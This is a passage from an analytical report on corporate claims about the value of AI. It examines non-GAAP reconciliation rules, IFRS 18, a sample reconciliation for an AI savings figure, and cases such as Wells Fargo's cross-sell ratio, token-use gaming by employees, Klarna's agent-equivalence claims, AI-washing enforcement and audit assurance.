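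Regulation G may not have caused all of this large improvement. The study's "after" period begins in mid-2001, when the SEC's concern became public, almost two years before the rule took effect. The improvement also depends on which companies the study includes. Among companies with results for at least 22 of the 26 quarters, the figure fell only from 29 cents to 22, a change that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that part of the improvement came from weaker companies leaving the data, as many did when the internet boom ended.

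Some companies responded by no longer reporting non-GAAP earnings. Kolev and colleagues identified 28 that had reported them in most quarters before the intervention and never did afterwards. Before these companies stopped, each dollar they excluded had predicted $1.71 of expenses over the next year, compared with 41 cents at other companies. So the companies that stopped were mostly those whose figures had been the least reliable, although 28 is a small number. Readers could also reconcile fewer of their press releases to GAAP, 55% compared with 71% for similar companies.

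Other companies seem to have relabelled their expenses. The vaguer exclusions improved, with a dollar predicting $1.07 of later expenses instead of $1.73, but special items got worse. A dollar of special items had predicted 56 cents of extra income over the next year, perhaps because restructuring cuts costs, and this fell to 27 cents. Kolev and colleagues think managers were moving recurring costs into special items, for example by counting ordinary severance pay as restructuring. A reconciliation shows that a company excluded a restructuring charge, but not whether everything in the charge belongs there.

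Restructurings may also have produced less benefit in the weak economy after 2001, which would lead to a similar result. But special items were worse at companies that had switched to them from other exclusions, which supports the relabelling explanation.

#### Whether reconciliation helped investors

Better-informed investors are a separate benefit from better exclusions. To test for it, Zhang and Zheng, in *The valuation impact of reconciling pro forma earnings to GAAP earnings*, collected 2,934 press releases from 1998 to 2001, before any rule required reconciliation. They scored each one from 0, for no explanation of the exclusions, to 4, for a full reconciliation table. A release that named the excluded items without giving amounts scored 1. Only 9% had a table, though another 40% printed complete GAAP and pro forma income statements, from which a reader could, with some effort, work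 out the difference.

The researchers adjusted the scores for characteristics that might affect both the quality of a reconciliation and the share price, such as a company's size and industry. They then split the releases in half by reconciliation quality and tested a trading strategy like the one Doyle and colleagues had used on each half. Buying companies with low exclusions and selling short those with high exclusions earned about 1% a month more than market risks explained among the worse-reconciled releases, but no significant excess return among the better-reconciled ones.

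After Regulation G, the researchers found no significant mispricing. The most convincing comparison is between 144 companies whose reconciliations improved and 51 whose reconciliations were already good. Before the rule, the strategy earned 1.8% a month among the 144, but that return disappeared afterwards. Among the 51, investors priced the exclusions correctly both before and after the rule. If a calmer stock market had caused the change, it should have affected both groups.

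The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The usual standard is 5%. The press releases issued under the rule also covered only 21 months, and a sample this small could miss some remaining mispricing.

Zhang and Zheng found no significant change in the quality of the exclusions, which seems to contradict Kolev and colleagues. Their sample was about a hundredth of the size, so they could have missed a real change. If Zhang and Zheng are right, reconciliation helped mainly by informing investors, and it can work even when companies keep excluding the same items.

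The rule's benefits may depend on continual enforcement. In 2016 the SEC tightened its guidance and began writing to companies about aggressive non-GAAP measures. Ashby and colleagues found that the persistence of exclusions fell noticeably afterwards, but it has since returned to nearly its 2016 level.

### Why operating measures escaped

Regulation G applies only to financial measures, which adjust an amount in the accounts. It explicitly excludes operating and statistical measures, such as numbers of subscribers or employees. A company can't reconcile its subscriber count because there is no GAAP figure to reconcile it to. Hours saved and the share of code written by AI fall outside the rule for the same reason.

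The SEC issued guidance on these measures in early 2020. When a company uses one in the part of its annual or quarterly report where managers discuss the results, the guidance asks it to explain:

- how it defines and calculates the measure
- why the measure is useful to investors
- how managers use it to run the business.

The company should also consider whether investors need to know the estimates used to calculate the number. If it changes the calculation method, it should disclose the change, the reasons for it and its effect, and it may need to recalculate earlier figures.

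A US company that applied this guidance to its figure for hours saved would have to describe the calculation and, if the hours came from a staff survey, should probably say so. A company that began to count lower loan losses as AI value, as Santander apparently did during 2026, would have to disclose the change. Both disclosures would help forecasters.

But the guidance sets no common definitions. One company can count code as AI-written if a programmer accepted a suggestion and then rewrote most of it, while another counts only code that nobody edited. Even if both describe their methods accurately, investors can't compare the percentages. The guidance also concerns formal reports, while executives often give figures for AI's value at conferences, in interviews and in press releases. General laws against misleading investors apply to those statements, but they don't require executives to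 define the figures.

### The FASB project

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, considered defining some of the financial measures that companies now define for themselves. The timeline in FASB's *Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2025) begins in December 2021, when the board discussed public feedback on such measures from a consultation on its future work. The board later asked for comments on whether to begin a project.

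In TXCPA's *FASB Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities Proposal* (2025), a committee of the Texas accountants' association said that existing non-GAAP disclosures already met investors' needs. It supported optional standard definitions for common measures, such as earnings before interest and tax, but opposed industry-specific definitions because of their complexity.

On 24 June 2026 the board decided not to take up the project and removed it from its research agenda, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 24 Meeting* (2026). US companies therefore can't expect standard definitions from the board for now.

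The project would have done little to improve AI value figures anyway. A standard definition of free cash flow (roughly operating cash minus spending on equipment) would make it easier to compare companies building data centres, but it wouldn't provide a method for calculating the savings from a chatbot.

### What IFRS 18 will cover

Most large companies outside the United States follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) or national versions of them. A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. EY (2026) notes that companies must apply it retrospectively, so their 2027 accounts will also show 2026 figures under the new standard.

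IFRS 18 requires companies to disclose some of their own measures, which it calls management-defined performance measures, in the audited notes to the accounts. Each is a subtotal of income and expenses that the company uses in public communications outside the accounts to express management's view of an aspect of the whole company's financial performance. The company has to explain how it calculates the measure and why it is useful, reconcile it to the nearest IFRS total, and disclose any changes. According to IFRScommunity's *Presentation and Disclosure of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*, the aim is to let readers compare the measure with those that IFRS defines.

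The definition excludes financial ratios, cash flow measures and non-financial measures such as active users, according to IFRScommunity's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*. A measure must also describe the whole company, as Disclosure Hub's *Management-defined performance measures* (2026) notes, so a bank's profit before AI spending would qualify but the savings from one call centre would not.

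Costs that AI helped a company avoid are a harder case, because they never appear in its accounts. On a related question, the IFRS Interpretations Committee tentatively concluded in June 2026 that a management-defined measure can include hypothetical income and expenses, meaning amounts the company has not recorded and never will (*IFRIC Update June 2026*, 2026). The committee took comments on this conclusion until 9 September.

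Suppose a bank introduces an AI tool in October that saves €1 million a month. The bank could report an adjusted annual profit as if it had used the tool since January, which would add €9 million that it never saved. Under the tentative conclusion, the adjusted profit could qualify, in which case the bank would have to show the €9 million in its reconciliation. The IFRS Interpretations Committee noted that readers can't tell whether a measure is a good one just because it is disclosed faithfully. Some readers may still trust the €9 million more because it appears in audited accounts.

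The same update says that confidential presentations to a few identifiable investors don't count as public communications. The figures that a private AI company shows to potential investors can therefore fall outside the standard.

The table applies the definitions to several types of AI value figures. This is an interpretation, since no regulator seems to have ruled on these figures specifically.

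| Figure | Regulation G | SEC guidance of 2020 | IFRS 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before AI costs | Covered | Regulation G applies instead | Covered |
| Profit including savings that never occurred | Covered | Regulation G applies instead | Probably covered |
| AI savings as a separate sum | Probably not covered | Covered in formal reports | Probably not covered |
| Hours saved, or share of code written by AI | Not covered | Covered in formal reports | Not covered |
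| Official expenses divided by official revenue | Not covered | Covered in formal reports | Not covered |

The third row matters most, because it includes Bank of America's $800 million and Santander's €194 million. Neither sum is an adjusted version of a line in the accounts, so the rules that require reconciliation probably don't apply to either. Santander might have to do more under European guidelines on "alternative performance measures", which define financial measures broadly and ask for a reconciliation. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), says these guidelines will continue to apply alongside IFRS 18.

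### A reconciliation for an AI savings figure

A company could still publish a reconciliation voluntarily. Suppose an insurer announces that AI saved it $100 million this year, and its accounts show that operating expenses fell from $2,000 million to $1,990 million. The reconciliation would be a table itemizing the difference between the $100 million saving and the $10 million fall in expenses.

| Line | $ million | Where the evidence is |
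|---|---|---|
| Published AI savings | 100 | Company's own calculation |
| Saved time that didn't lower costs | −55 | Not in the accounts |
| New staff the insurer avoided hiring | −20 | Not in the accounts |
| *Lower spending credited to AI* | *25* | Payroll and invoices show the spending but not the cause |
| AI licences and computing | −12 | Invoices |
| Training staff and checking the AI's work | −8 | Payroll, if staff record their time |
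| *Net reduction credited to AI* | *5* | |
| Office closures | +35 | Rent and payroll |
| Pay rises | −30 | Payroll |
| **Fall in operating expenses** | **10** | Income statement |

Three of these lines have no real counterpart in the accounts. The first is saved time that didn't lower costs, and the insurer has only its own estimate of it. Some of that time may have produced extra sales, which would appear in revenue.

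The line for avoided hiring depends on the baseline. If the insurer handled 10% more claims with the same staff, it may have avoided $20 million of wages, even though its payroll didn't fall. Subtracting the $20 million here means only that the avoided wages didn't reduce expenses below last year's level. The best evidence would be a hiring plan approved before the insurer introduced the AI, together with the number of claims it expected and the number it handled.

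The last of the three is the $25 million credited to AI. The accounts can confirm that the insurer spent less on staff and suppliers, but not that AI was the reason. If it reassigned $10 million of the savings from office closures to AI, every total would still match the accounts. Only a comparison with similar offices that didn't have the AI could show which split was right.

Pro forma earnings depend less on estimates than AI savings figures do. AT&T removed some of the expenses it had recorded, so every line in its reconciliation was an amount in its books. An AI savings figure starts with the expenses a company believes it would have had without AI. A reconciliation can disclose these estimates but can't verify them.

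The table would still prevent some errors. If several managers claimed the same saving, the lines would total more than the fall in expenses, and the insurer would have to find the duplicates or invent a cost to offset them. Readers could also see that the $100 million is a gross benefit and that only $5 million of it reduced expenses after the cost of the AI.

The insurer could abuse the table the way companies apparently abused special items, for instance by counting AI training as a cost of closing offices. Using the same lines every year, with last year's amounts beside them, would make this easier to notice. If the insurer changed a definition, it could show the result under both definitions for a year.

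A figure that combines several kinds of benefit needs more than one reconciliation table. Santander would have to split its €194 million into revenue, expenses and loan-loss provisions, and reconcile each part to a different line of its accounts.

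## When a reported measure becomes a target or a sales claim

Even a clearly defined measure can become uninformative once people have a reason to raise it. Suppose a bank publishes the number of prompts its staff send to an AI assistant. If managers start to reward heavy users, some staff will game the measure by sending prompts they don't need. The count will still be accurate, but it will be a worse guide to how much useful work staff do with AI. If the bank tells investors that twice as many prompts means twice the productivity, it is presenting a true number misleadingly, which is different from making a false statement by inventing the number.

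When staff game a measure, it rises while finished work or sales stay flat. The company can usually stop this by ending the reward for raising the measure. Readers can often detect a misleading presentation by comparing it with the company's accounts, and a proper definition beside the number would help them correct it. False statements are harder to catch because the evidence is inside the company, and exposing them usually takes an investigator with legal powers or an employee who discloses it.

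Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had all three problems with a single key performance indicator.

### Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio

From at least 2000 until 2016, Wells Fargo published this ratio for its retail bank:

Cross-sell ratio = accounts and other products ÷ households that bank with it

The bank presented a rising ratio as proof that it was good at selling customers more of what they needed. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020) against the bank, debit cards were the largest product category in the ratio. The bank counted each product until the product was closed. It usually closed an empty checking account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could count for up to four years.

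The bank raised its branch sales goals nearly every year through 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the bank thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Managers checked employees' sales daily or even hourly and threatened to fire those who fell short, according to the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

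Thousands of employees responded by "gaming" the goals, as the bank itself put it. Some forged signatures to open accounts without customers' knowledge, then moved the customers' money into them so the accounts would count as funded. Others persuaded friends and relatives to open accounts they would never use. The bank based each year's goals on the previous year's growth, including the fake sales, so gaming in one year made the next year's goal harder to reach honestly. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and fired over 5,300.

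Before the scandal broke, Tim Sloan, who later became Wells Fargo's chief executive, defended the bank's cross-sell ratio in American Banker's *Wells Has Fingers Crossed Over Cross Sales Profits*. He said the bank had made the ratio hard to game and that bankers "don't get credit for selling you three checking accounts." The SEC's order describes millions of secondary accounts and products, many of which customers never used.

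#### What investors heard

Wells Fargo called cross-selling the "cornerstone" of its business model and described its approach to selling as "needs-based". Its cross-sell ratio at the end of 2013 was 0.11 higher than a year earlier, and the bank announced it as a record. The SEC found that 0.04 of the increase came from a type of account that the bank had started counting without disclosing the change. The other 0.07 came from accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year.

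The bank also gave the SEC a false answer about how it calculated the ratio. In January 2015 it said that it counted products "used by customers", although executives knew that customers didn't use many of them.

According to a second SEC order, the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020) against former chief executive John Stumpf, managers showed him in January 2016 that the latest reported ratio of 6.13 would be 5.17 if it included only products in active use. The reported ratio therefore overstated use by 19%. (The order against the bank gives a smaller share, up to 10%, but counts only products unused for 12 months.) The bank considered publishing the lower ratio but decided against it, partly because investors might ask about its past sales practices.

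Instead, it changed which households it counted. From August 2016 it included only those that had a checking account with it, which raised the ratio for February 2016 from 6.09 to 6.28. It disclosed this change and recalculated the earlier figures, so investors could still see that the ratio was falling.

An investor who compared the ratio with another bank's would have been off by about a fifth because of the 19% error. Extrapolating the ratio's 2013 growth would have been a worse mistake for a forecaster, because none of that growth came from customers using more products. The OCC says that the pressure on staff also produced more legitimate sales than the bank would otherwise have made, so part of the ratio reflected real business.

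Wells Fargo stopped publishing the ratio in January 2017, according to CNN (2017). The SEC later found that the bank had committed fraud from 2012 to 2016 and imposed a $500 million penalty, part of a $3 billion settlement that included the Justice Department. The SEC said in *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) that it would distribute the $500 million to investors who had lost money. In the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, the bank admitted almost the same facts as the SEC had found. Stumpf paid $2.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, settled with the SEC in 2023 without admitting its allegations and separately agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

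### Employees who compete to use AI

In 2026, several technology companies found that employees were gaming a measure of AI use, the number of tokens they used. Tokens are the units of text or other data that AI models process and AI companies charge for. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their token counts, according to The Decoder.

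Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user averaged 281 billion, 400 times as many. Fortune (2026) estimated that this person's usage could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The actual cost may have been much lower, because AI companies usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

Amazon employees used an internal tool called MeshClaw to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Amazon had said that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers looked at it anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. So employees can treat a measure as a target even if the company attaches no formal reward to it. Amazon dropped its tracking,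 and senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to Fortune (2026).

Token counts from such a period are a poor guide to useful work. Suppose 1,000 employees each use a million tokens a day productively, for a total of a billion. Twenty of them then start running idle agents that use another 100 million each. The company's total triples to three billion, although nobody is doing more useful work. The median employee still uses a million tokens, so the median is a better measure than the total of how widely staff use AI.

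SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, argues that the reports about Meta and Uber are overstated. (Uber reportedly spent its whole 2026 AI budget in about four months.) It attributes their problems to poor incentives that it did not find at the other organisations it spoke to. This caution is useful because the best-documented cases come from a few technology companies, and nobody has published the share of tokens used on useless tasks.

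SemiAnalysis also found that token budgets have become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some employees now stretch their budget by doing part of their work in Microsoft's Copilot, which their company pays for by subscription. A company that switched from rewarding token use to limiting it during 2026 could therefore report a fall in token use even if its staff got more useful work out of AI.

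#### Targets for AI-written code

Some executives set targets for the share of code that AI writes. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in September 2025 that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than 50% by October. He had already fired some engineers who had not tried AI coding tools after he told everyone to.

Engineers could meet such a target without producing any more software. Suppose they write 1,000 lines a day, 400 of them with AI. If the AI starts taking 600 lines to do what it did in 400, its share rises from 40% to 50% of a new total of 1,200 lines, but the programs do the same things as before. Engineers could also raise the share by accepting the AI's suggestions and then rewriting them. There is no evidence that Coinbase's engineers did either, but outsiders couldn't have detected it from the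 percentage.

Armstrong's 40% was probably more informative than any figure he could have given after announcing the target. Google's 75% is likewise better evidence if its engineers had no reason to aim for it. A company could make the measure harder to game by counting only AI-written code that is still in use six months later.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI doing people's jobs. In February 2024 it said its AI customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve profit by $40 million that year, Fortune (2024) reported. The assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Its average conversation lasted two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

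Klarna's figure of 700 agents was plausible. The company said that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. At 11 minutes each, these would have taken people about 420,000 hours. That is a month of full-time work for roughly 2,600 agents handling one chat at a time, or for 700 agents handling nearly four at once. The figure would still be too high if customers took their simpler questions to the assistant, because a person would have needed less than 11 minutes for those.

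Klarna has updated the claim several times.

| Date | Equivalent full-time agents | Financial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million more profit expected in 2024 |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million saved |
| February 2026 | 800 | Not given |

CX Dive (2025) reported the November figures from an earnings call, and Fortune (2026) reported the February 2026 figure, which may just be rounded. It is unclear what period the $60 million covers. If it is an annual sum, the benefit has grown by half since 2024. If it is Klarna's total savings since the launch, and the company did save $40 million in 2024, then it saved only $20 million in the first nine months of 2025, and its annual rate of savings has fallen by a third.

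#### Quality and rehiring

In May 2025, Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, which Finextra described as an acknowledgment that customers often still want to talk to a human. Yet in an earnings report that month, Klarna said customer satisfaction had remained steady and its AI assistant provided service "at a fraction of the previous cost", according to CX Dive. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said there had been "too much focus on cost", CX Dive reported.

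Both statements could be true. An average satisfaction score can hold steady while a minority of customers with difficult problems get worse service and the rest get faster answers. Siemiatkowski says that satisfaction with the agents Klarna has hired is "through the roof", but he gave no score to compare with the assistant's. An "equivalent agents" figure measures how much work the assistant does, so it would be 700 whether it did that work well or badly.

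Klarna's rehiring doesn't show that its savings were false either. A company could hire 50 people for difficult cases while its AI assistant takes over the work of 150 others. Six months after the rehiring began, Klarna reported that its assistant was doing the work of more agents than in 2024, although International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists it among companies whose AI failed to deliver the expected results.

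#### Klarna's accounts

Klarna's accounts provide some support for its claims. Sales and marketing expenses fell by 16%, or about $31 million, to $161 million in the first nine months of 2024. Wayt (2024), in *Klarna's AI Savings*, took the company's results as some evidence that AI was making a difference. The accounts aren't enough to determine how much of the fall AI caused, since a company can also cut these expenses by buying fewer advertisements.

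In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Klarna said that revenue had grown by 104% since the end of 2022 while operating expenses had fallen by 8% and headcount by 49%. Revenue per employee reached $1.24 million, which the company attributes to "AI-enabled productivity". But the revenue growth would have roughly doubled revenue per employee even if headcount had not changed, and much of that growth must have come from lending more and serving more shoppers. The fall in headcount roughly doubled the figure again. Revenue per employee also leaves out contractors, so a company can raise it by outsourcing.

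The starting date also affects how much AI appears to have contributed. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* dates the halving of headcount from the beginning of 2022. Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff that May, and ChatGPT was not released until November. Measuring from January would count those layoffs as an effect of AI.

Klarna expects its headcount to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If the company hired nobody, headcount would fall below 2,000 in two years at that rate, and to about 1,200 in four. The plan therefore allows for a good deal of hiring and is less dramatic than "AI will replace a third of the staff" suggests.

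Klarna's announcement of its results for the second quarter of 2026 quotes Siemiatkowski as saying, "We measure our progress in transaction margin dollars" (Klarna, 2026). This measure is roughly revenue minus the cost of processing payments, borrowing money and covering bad loans, and it rose by 42% in a year to $446 million. It may suit a lender well, but it would not include most of the wages that an AI assistant saves, so its growth is not evidence about the savings Klarna announced in 2024.

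### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

A company that announces layoffs can blame falling sales, past overhiring or AI, and investors will probably prefer the AI explanation. The number of jobs cut may be accurate, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of how much work AI has taken over.

Suppose a company with 10,000 employees lays off 1,000 and says AI made them unnecessary. The announcement would be the same whether or not output per employee had risen. If the company still produces as much as before, output per employee has risen by 11%. If its output has fallen by 10% because customers are buying less, output per employee hasn't changed, and the company would probably have cut the jobs without AI.

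Mark Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Ma describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Announcements of AI investment and AI-related job cuts became more frequent together. Ma thinks this reflects a deliberate strategy, and some companies made the cuts first to free up money for AI. But both kinds of announcement would also have increased if AI had become a more popular explanation for whatever companies were doing.

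Share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced such layoffs. Shares in a few companies, including the payments firm Block, did well, but in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Ma takes this as a sign that hidden costs of the layoffs cancel out the gains. Investors may also have expected the layoffs already, or treated them as a sign of weak demand. Whichever explanation is right, investors did not treat the average announcement as news of a large AI gain.

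The researchers also found that employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews overall, and that companies where employees felt better about AI were more productive. Ma concludes that layoffs make workers fear AI and that this fear lowers productivity. The mechanism is plausible, since employees who expect a tool to replace them have little reason to help make it work. But the link could also run the other way, because a struggling company is likely to have low productivity, job cuts and unhappy staff all at once. Tracking companies before and after a layoff, alongside similar companies that made no cuts, would help separate the two explanations.

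Forecasters who count AI layoffs should subtract later rehiring. International Business Times UK reports that the carmaker Ford is also bringing people back, but companies have much less reason to publicise rehiring than to publicise the original cuts.

### False claims about AI

People often call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) uses the term for everything from claiming to use AI that doesn't exist to omitting that people check its output. US authorities have mostly pursued the more blatant examples. Four cases show what they can prove.

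| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities say was true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It couldn't support the claim | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
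| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Settled in January 2025 with no fine |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Contractors did so by hand | Founder charged in April 2025 |

The SEC brought all four cases, and federal prosecutors in New York also charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million from investors while the app's automation rate was effectively zero. These remain allegations unless a court finds them true or he admits them. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

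In each case, investigators could check a specific claim against facts inside the company. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it hadn't used its clients' data, but continued to advertise that it did. Presto at first used another company's technology while presenting the product as its own. Although this claim was proven false, the SEC decided not to fine Presto, partly because of its poor finances.

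None of these cases concerned savings that a company claimed from its own use of AI. Such a claim would be much harder to disprove. If a bank said AI saved it $800 million, investigators would have to show that its estimate of what it would have spent without AI was unreasonable, not just wrong, or that executives didn't believe the estimate.

### Why enforcement rarely reaches a selective figure

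US law covers statements that are literally true but misleading. Wells Fargo's ratio was an arithmetically correct count of products, and the SEC still treated it as part of a fraud. But the investigators had unusually good evidence, including a false description of the ratio, internal emails and a second ratio that executives chose not to publish. In a 2012 email, a manager explained that the bank's leaders had set unattainable goals because they were "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric."

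Under some provisions, the SEC can find an executive liable for negligence without proving that they lied. It applied these provisions to Stumpf, finding that he had unreasonably relied on assurances from Tolstedt and others. An executive who approves an AI savings figure after several warnings that it is wrong could face a similar finding.

Companies face much less legal risk when they stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, decided in April 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that a pure omission does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that deals with misleading statements. An omission can violate that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Suppose a bank announces that one AI project saved $50 million and doesn't mention ten others that saved nothing. Investors might have a case if the bank implied that the project was typical.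 If it only described the project, it has probably done nothing illegal, though this kind of selective disclosure inflates published averages.

Enforcement is also slow. The SEC's order came more than three years after Wells Fargo stopped publishing its ratio, and six years after the bank announced a record ratio for 2013. Forecasters who used false figures from 2025 might not learn they were false until the 2030s, so they can't treat the lack of a case against a company as evidence that its figures are right.

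### Comparing what companies say about AI with what they invest

Regulators investigate one company at a time, but researchers can compare thousands of companies' statements with evidence that is harder to fake, such as patents, job advertisements and research spending. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites a study by Li (2025) that compared US companies' talk about AI with their research spending and AI patents, and found a large mismatch in about 10.8% of company-quarters (one company's results for one quarter). The paper also reports that two studies of Chinese companies found rates of 12% to 15%, and that another study found inflated AI claims were concentrated just before companies issued shares.

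Wen and Guo's data cover 4,892 Chinese listed companies from 2019 to mid-2025. They first flagged a company-quarter as suspicious if the company was in the top 25% of its industry for talk about AI and the bottom 25% for investment in it. If talk and investment were unrelated, this rule would flag about 6% of the sample (25% of 25%), and it could never flag much more than 25%.

The researchers report 21,847 flagged cases out of 88,412, or 24.7%. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that nearly all of the companies that talked most about AI were among those that invested least. The researchers may have applied the rule differently from how they describe it, so the count is not a reliable estimate of how common AI washing is. A more reliable figure is the 1,247 company-quarters, 1.4% of the sample, in which China's securities regulator had confirmed a violation related to AI statements.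 This share is far below the 12% to 15% from the other Chinese studies, possibly because regulators act only on what they can prove, though many of the mismatches may also be innocent.

Investment is also a weak test of AI savings. A bank that buys its AI from a supplier may save a lot of money without filing any AI patents or hiring many AI specialists, and a company with hundreds of specialists may save nothing. A lack of patents and specialists is a good reason to doubt a company that says it develops advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary user of AI has saved what it claims.

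## What independent checking has corrected

Patents and job advertisements are only indirect evidence of what AI has done for a company. A reviewer with access to its payroll, invoices and usage logs could test the savings figure directly. Every listed company's financial auditor already has that kind of access, but is not required to check most company figures on AI savings and returns.

An audit opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. Under the US standard, AS 2710, the auditor must read the rest of the annual report and consider whether anything in it materially conflicts with the financial statements, but need not verify it. The international standard, ISA 720, also requires the auditor to compare this material with what the audit team learned during the audit. Pro forma earnings, customer counts and AI savings mostly fall under these limited requirements, or under neither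 standard if executives give them only in a press release or at a conference.

Auditors catch few errors by reading a company's AI savings figure against its accounts, because the accounts have no line for AI to compare it with. An auditor would notice if a bank claimed AI savings larger than its total expenses, but would have no reason to object if it claimed $200 million and had saved only $60 million.

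### What the levels of assurance mean

A company that wants more can pay for assurance on a particular figure. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) describes two main levels. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer studies how the company produced the number, judges where errors are most likely, tests a sample of the underlying data in detail, and gives an opinion that the figure is materially correct. For limited assurance, the reviewer relies more on what managers say, checks fewer documents, and states only that nothing they came across suggests the figure is wrong.

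Suppose a bank reports that an AI assistant saved two million hours. In a limited review, the reviewer might ask the project manager about the method and check the multiplication. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer might also pick several hundred users at random and compare their usage logs with the hours the bank credited to them.

Both levels have the same weakness for AI savings. The reviewer judges the figure against stated criteria, and the company would probably write those itself, because no accounting standard supplies any. If the bank's criterion is "hours saved, as estimated by staff in a survey", a reviewer can confirm the two million hours even if staff really saved one million, because the bank followed its stated method.

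### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what makes checkers honest comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

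The old system had many formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

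The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

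The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the auditors' reports were there. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings had been 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system closed between 50% and 70% of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 out of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired it than at the plants that had, so replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't explain the improvement.

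The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately.

The experiment supports the view that companies shouldn't pay their own checkers, but it doesn't isolate payment as the cause, because the researchers introduced the reforms as one package. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the sampling. If the plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat readings. Assigning auditors by lottery would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The researchers did find some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus by itself improved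 reporting in the second year.

So a bank that let someone else pay the reviewer of its AI savings might gain little accuracy if nobody ever repeated the reviewer's work. Repeating it would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second engineer can take another reading at the same chimney 10 days later. A second reviewer at the bank couldn't measure how long last March's calls would have taken without AI.

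### What assured companies report about their emissions

Companies calculate their carbon emissions much as they calculate hours saved, by multiplying a quantity they know, such as litres of fuel bought, by a coefficient. They can choose a favourable coefficient or leave out part of the business, and in many countries they have not had to let anyone check.

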